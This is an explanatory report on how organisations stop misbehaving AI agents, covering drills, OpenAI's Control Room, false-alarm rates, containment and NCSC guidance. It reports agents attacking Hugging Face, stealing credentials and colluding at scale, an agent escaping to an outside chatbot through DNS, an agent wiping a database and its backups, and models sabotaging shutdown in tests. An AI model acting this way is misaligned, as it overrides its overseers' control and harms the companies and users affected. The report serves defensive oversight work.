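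A law requiring just a working switch would address only the last of the four stages. OpenAI's staff were deciding whether to stop the test on 27 June, so they evidently believed somebody could stop it. Knight could have disconnected its system too. California's requirement to state the conditions in advance would have come closer to providing what both companies lacked, though a developer could satisfy it with conditions too vague to help anyone during an incident.

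### Evidence and analogy

Few of the findings from cockpits and hospitals have been tested on engineers. The table separates what researchers have measured elsewhere from what is known about computing.

| Finding | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from computing |
|---|---|---|
| People with a written list miss fewer steps | Randomised trials in simulated medical crises | Google's threefold claim, without data |
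| Accuracy fades within months without practice | Pooled studies of practical skills | No measurements |
| Varied practice helps people handle an unfamiliar fault | A simulator experiment with 20 pilots | No measurements |
| People fail to act on a warning when nobody has set a threshold for stopping | Accident investigations | Knight Capital and OpenAI |
| A hasty fix can make the fault worse | Kegworth, Three Mile Island | Knight Capital |

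The last two findings have direct support from computing, but only from individual cases. Investigators write reports on serious failures, not on incidents where an engineer without a playbook made the right decision. The cases can therefore show that a missing threshold is dangerous, but not how often it leads to harm.

The evidence for checklists transfers better than most, even though it comes from hospitals. The teams in those trials had minutes to act, as on-call engineers usually do, and checklists helped them remember steps under pressure, which engineers must also do. Reading a page for twenty seconds would have taken less than 1 percent of Knight's 45 minutes and a negligible part of OpenAI's two weeks.

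Engineers who shut down automated systems have less reason than pilots to memorise long procedures. Even the best-drilled engineer will be too late to stop a program that does its harm in two seconds, and if the harm takes an hour, there is time to read the instructions. Drills are probably most valuable for the decision to stop. An engineer who has paused a live system ten times in exercises, and has seen managers accept the consequences, may hesitate less in a real incident. This is an inference from how drills work elsewhere, and engineers may hesitate for reasons that practice does not change, such as worry about their jobs.

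The figures on how quickly skills fade apply only roughly here. They come mostly from manual tasks, while engineers more often have trouble interpreting an alert. A company that copied the airlines' interval of six or 12 months between checks would be guessing. It might reasonably drill more often, because its systems change much faster than a Boeing 737 and last year's stop command may no longer work.

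Experienced responders recommend preparation. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in slides published by NIST that teams that respond well have made their decisions beforehand and are no faster than other teams. He advises each team to draw up a decision tree showing what it can isolate and the consequences of doing nothing. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails. Both ideas are sensible, but neither source is a trial of whether preparation improves the response.

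No published trial appears to have measured whether shutdown drills make on-call engineers faster or more accurate. This is surprising, because such a trial would be easier to run than the medical ones. A company could stage faults in a copy of its own system, randomly assign engineers to a playbook, a drill, both or neither, and record how long they took to stop the faulty job. It would also need to include harmless alarms and count unnecessary shutdowns, because measuring speed alone would reward engineers who stopped everything.

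If half of the engineers without a drill let a dangerous job continue, and drilling reduced that to a quarter, the trial would need 58 engineers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The largest technology companies have that many people on call.

For now, the delays in recent incidents suggest that noticing a problem deserves at least as much effort as deciding how to respond. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's AI models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. Mitiga sells monitoring, so it has an interest in making this point, but practicing how to shut the system down would not have shortened the delay.

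## How automated shutdown differs from a trained crew

An on-call engineer may need 20 seconds to find and read a page of a playbook. A program that contains the same steps can start them in a fraction of a second, which removes most of the trade-off between looking up the steps and acting from memory. The program runs the same stored steps every time and has no slower, more reliable version to look up, so the break-even rule no longer applies.

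A *stop order* is an instruction from a person or a monitor to stop a running job or agent. An organisation that automates its stop orders can respond both quickly and completely, but it must still decide when the program should act. If it sets the wrong condition, the program will do the wrong thing just as quickly.

### Crew and machine compared

| | Trained crew | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
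| Recall | May forget steps or add some from habit | Runs the same steps every time |
| Startle | May lose a second or two | None, though heavy load can slow it |
| Decay | Accuracy fades within months without practice | A change elsewhere in the system can disable it unnoticed |
| Judgement | May notice that the procedure doesn't fit | Acts whenever its preset condition occurs |
| Shared failures | Mistakes vary from crew to crew, unless training was at fault | One defect affects every copy |

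The clearest advantage of an automated shutdown is that it runs every step as written. Several of the pilots Au tested added steps that had worked for them before. A program won't do that, although it will repeat any mistake its author made. A loud bang won't disrupt it either. But programs can still slow down at a bad moment, as Knight Capital's monitoring screen did when trading was heavy.

A pilot's accuracy fades with time, whereas shutdown code can stop working because the systems around it change. Suppose an engineer moves a job to new servers in April and nobody updates the stop command. The command may do nothing when somebody needs it in June, with no sign of trouble before then. A company can guard against this by testing the command automatically after every change, which costs far less than sending a pilot to a simulator.

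People do better than automated systems when the situation falls outside the preset condition. Two of Au's pilots realised they had the wrong page because its instructions were for preparing to land, and they were parked. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX had no comparable check and pushed the nose down because the reading from a single faulty sensor met its condition.

Automated shutdown differs less from a trained crew when the monitor is an AI model, because it can flag behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for. It can also misjudge that behaviour, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a fixed rule avoids. People may also have to spot failures that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests had not caught these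 failures, and the company paused access to the model.

When one program handles every shutdown, a single defect can make them all fail together. Suppose 100 jobs need stopping and each has its own engineer, who has a 1 percent chance of failing independently of the others. On average one job keeps running, and it is almost impossible that all 100 do. If one program is responsible for all 100 jobs and has a 1 percent chance of containing a defect that prevents it from stopping any of them, the average is still one job, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 keep running. That outcome may be much worse than 100 separate failures if the agents in those jobs can help one another. However, engineers can fix every copy of the program with one repair, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one at a time.

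### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any of its research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) and the technology news site CIOL, Control Room acts on the *inference engine*, the software that runs an AI model and produces its output.

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves an AI agent, it must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
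2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation, and then generates the output.
4. If a researcher or a monitor decides that the job must stop, they send a stop order with the identifier, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. The engine refuses the job's later requests. OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the longest time between the stop order and the end of model output.

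The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the system does not have to check every request afresh. An engine can presumably keep using an old authorisation until the stored answer expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. Engineers call this design *fail-closed*, and a reactor's control rods are another example. The design protects against an agent that disables the service, but an ordinary outage also needlessly stops every job at once. At an illustrative uptime of 99.9 percent, research would stop for almost nine hours a year.

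That gives hurried engineers a reason to run a model outside the system. According to CIOL, OpenAI continuously checks for unauthorised inference engines that could bypass the controls. Nobody outside the company has published an assessment showing that OpenAI has closed every way around them.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its research jobs belong to many teams and change often, so their code is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Suppose 200 jobs each had their own stop mechanism, and each mechanism had a 99 percent chance of working after the latest round of changes. The chance that all of them worked would be

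0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

With only three versions of the inference code to maintain, it would be 0.99³, or about 97 percent. A defect in one would affect many jobs, but three versions are few enough to test thoroughly.

The identifier also lets OpenAI stop one job without stopping the others. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Staff should find it easier to order a stop if it halts only the suspicious job and not a whole research programme.

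Control Room covers OpenAI's research but not ChatGPT. The company says it already has ways to take ChatGPT's models offline. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the 35-second figure or said how often it has used the system.

### What the 35 seconds leaves out

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives a stop order, so they cover only the last of the four stages of a response. By then, a person or an automated system must already have detected the problem, identified it and decided to stop the job.

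An incident in September 2026, before the announcement, shows how long those stages can take. CIOL reports that an agent in training used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes after that. The training run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert because staff were unsure whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically.

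If the reviewer had sent a stop order when acknowledging the alert, and Control Room had taken the full 35 seconds, the response would have lasted less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would have shortened that further by less than 4 percent. OpenAI would have gained far more from deciding beforehand whether the monitor or the reviewer should give the order.

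Hugging Face's records of the July attack give a rough idea of what an agent can do during such delays. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions that it could reconstruct, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is 6,466 minutes, so the average was

17,600 / 6,466 ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

At that rate, agents take about 160 actions during an hour of human review and about 80 in the half hour that OpenAI's rule allows for dismissing an alert. In 35 seconds, they take one or two. An automatic stop is therefore a large improvement on human review, provided the monitor has recognised the problem.

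The average is a poor measure of harm. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A Hugging Face employee said that whenever the agent made a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. But the agents also opened a single stored secret that held 136 keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. One or two actions in 35 seconds could be harmless failures or could include opening that secret.

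Agents also work in bursts much faster than 2.7 actions a minute. Vallas's *Containing AI agents of chaos* describes an agent at a company called PocketOS that was trying to fix an apparent configuration or credential problem. It found a credential with too many permissions in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the company's entire customer database and the backups in nine seconds. A stop order sent at the first deletion could have taken effect 26 seconds after the wipe finished. Vallas works for a security company that has an interest in such stories.

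The better protection against harm that fast is *containment*, or limiting what a faulty or misbehaving system can reach, whether or not anyone has stopped it. If the credential had not been able to delete backups, PocketOS could have restored its data from them.

### False trips when real incidents are rare

A monitor that rarely makes a mistake can still stop many harmless jobs. Suppose a company runs 100,000 research jobs a year and an agent does something dangerous in one job out of 10,000. The monitor catches nine out of ten dangerous jobs and raises a false alarm in one out of 200 harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its own.

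The company has ten dangerous jobs in the year, and the monitor stops nine of them. It also stops

99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

harmless ones. Only about one stop in 57 is genuine, although the monitor is right about 99.5 percent of the harmless jobs. The table shows how this changes with fewer false alarms.

| False alarms among harmless jobs | False trips a year | Genuine stops a year | Share of stops that are genuine |
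|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 9 | 64% |

Even the first row may be acceptable if each false trip wastes little time. The monitor causes about 56 false trips for each dangerous job it stops. If a false trip wastes an hour, stopping a dangerous job has to save more than 56 hours. OpenAI lost two weeks, or 336 hours, to one of its pauses after the July attack, so the monitor would easily be worth having. But if each false trip wastes a day, the company would lose 56 days to save 14, and only preventing harm to outsiders could justify the monitor. Saving a job's progress often, so that it can restart where it left off, may therefore be as useful as improving the monitor.

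Requiring two monitors to agree, as reactor designers do with sensors, would also reduce false trips. If the monitors made their mistakes independently, the 500 false trips would fall to two or three a year, and the share of dangerous jobs they caught would drop from 90 to 81 percent. Two AI monitors with similar training would probably make some of the same mistakes, though, so false trips would fall by less.

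False trips also change how people behave. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports a warning from the security company Check Point that users look for ways round security controls that interrupt work too readily. Automating the stop does not remove this problem, because somebody usually has to approve the restart. After 50 false trips in a row, that person may approve the next restart without checking what caused the trip.

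Check Point would instead keep the full stop as a last resort. If an outsider has hijacked an agent, the company wants an immediate automatic stop. If the agent is pursuing its task too single-mindedly, software can block the dangerous step and offer a safe one. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without controls. The experiments are only modest evidence, because Check Point sells security software and the tests took place in a research setting. Offering a safe step resembles a safe first action in a cockpit, since a wrong guess by the software does little harm.

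ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a framework for finding the lowest-risk cyber defence actions to automate. This often means using software that advises a person but makes no changes itself. Full automation is suitable for stopping a research job that can restart the same afternoon, but not for disconnecting a hospital's records system.

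### Actions that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent prevents its next decision but does not undo the earlier ones. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system, which will process it whether or not the agent is still running. Staff have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and, if it is pending, ask the other system to cancel it. Similarly, stopping an agent prevents further changes to customer records but leaves any wrong entries in place.

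A business could give itself more time by holding large payments for an hour before releasing them. A stop order within that hour could cancel the payment along with the agent's work, if engineers have connected the stop order to the payment hold. The hold would also delay legitimate payments, so it makes more sense for large transfers than for small ones.

Programs that an agent has started can also keep running. Control Room blocks further model output, but the research process that requested it may continue. Suppose an agent has written and launched a script that deletes one file every second. The script runs without the model, so it will delete 3,600 files in the next hour unless somebody stops it separately.

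Some of these programs may be on other companies' computers. In July the agents used four accounts at outside services and launched the main attack from an access point that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. OpenAI could have cut off its models, but it would have needed the owners' help to remove anything the agents had left on those computers.

A sudden stop can create new problems if it interrupts a task. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave staff with two incomplete databases to reconcile.

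### Stops that do not rely on the agent

An agent consists of an AI model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (Homeland Security Newswire) points out that telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use those tools. *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* (Live Science, 2025) reports that some AI models, now old, occasionally sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests even when told to allow the shutdown.

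An automated shutdown should take away something the agent needs and cannot restore by itself, such as model output, network access or credentials. This also works against ordinary faults, such as a program that has frozen and no longer reads its instructions. Control Room meets this requirement because the inference engine stops responding. It would fail the requirement if an agent could obtain the credentials to change Control Room's records, and in July OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for a security tool.

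The Homeland Security Newswire article proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. It recommends running the drill with the agents working as a team, before they get access to real systems. An investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Drilling one agent at a time would not have shown whether OpenAI could stop such a group.

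In a thorough drill, engineers might issue the stop order while several agents are mid-task and record the time of each agent's last action. They could then test whether the agents' credentials still work, look for scripts and scheduled jobs that kept running, and check whether one agent had passed unfinished work to another. They should trust these checks over anything an agent reports about itself.

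The article also calls for confidence that agents will obey an order to stop, but a drill is weak evidence of this because an agent that complies in a test may behave differently in another situation. A drill that shows the credentials no longer work is better evidence, because the result does not depend on how the agent behaves.

Software can repeat a drill far more often than people can. Twenty successful stops in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. After 300 successes, the upper limit is about 1 percent. An airline pilot who practises one stop at each of two simulator visits a year would take 150 years to reach 300, while a company could run 300 automated drills over a weekend. The drills should vary, because Casner's pilots had trouble when familiar emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms.

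### The NCSC's guidance

The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. Organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The agency recognises that ending the agent's process may not be enough, so it also wants organisations to be able to cut the agent's network access quickly and disconnect it from the computers that run its model.

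Cutting the link to the model, as Control Room does, prevents new decisions, but a script may keep running. Cutting the network stops that script from reaching outside systems, but it can still damage local files until somebody ends the process. None of these measures recalls a payment that has already been made. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to run agents, their supporting systems and the model separately where they can. This separation should make it easier to cut one off without the others.

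Much of the guidance is about containing an agent before anything goes wrong. It advises organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs, write down what it must not do and deny it network access by default. It ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection. An agent at the strictest level cannot send a payment to a bank, so a delay in stopping it does less harm, but it also cannot do many of the jobs businesses want agents for.

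Credentials should expire as soon as practical. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and the system does not renew it after a stop order, any copy the agent has hidden will expire within 15 minutes. A credential that lasts a year might still work for months unless somebody remembers to cancel it.

The NCSC suggests running experiments first during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. It also asks organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace. With such tracing, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI during the attack, provided the agents had kept their identifying marks.

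The recommendations are based on recent incidents, and the agency expects to replace them with formal guidance as the evidence improves. They include no figure comparable to the nuclear industry's 30 minutes for how quickly a stop has to work, so one reader could take "immediately" to mean one second and another could take it to mean ten minutes.

### What people still have to do

People have to choose the conditions for an automatic stop, and they can do so without time pressure, as an airline crew calculates V1 at the gate. They also have to decide who acts on alerts that don't meet those conditions, so that nobody is left unsure, as OpenAI's staff were in September.

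The NCSC recommends naming the people or groups responsible for each agent. Gulf News adds that a business should agree beforehand on who can stop an agent and who can approve a restart, who may be different people. An engineer on night duty should be able to stop a job alone, because a needless stop usually does little harm. A restart is less urgent and can be more dangerous, so it makes sense to require a second person who has seen the evidence and whose deadlines don't depend on the job.

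When the screen goes blank, the agent may still be running and may only have stopped reporting. Before the restart, staff have to trace what the agent did, checking for unfinished payments, wrong records, copied credentials and scheduled work. They also need to notify any outside company the agent reached. The NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter, since an agent with enough access might change the evidence.

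The work that follows a shutdown requires people who know the system well, but automatic shutdown gives them fewer chances to learn it, as Bainbridge objected long ago. Drills should therefore also cover what happens after the stop has worked. An exercise could begin with an agent already halted by the system, an unknown number of payments in transit and a manager who wants the job running again by noon.
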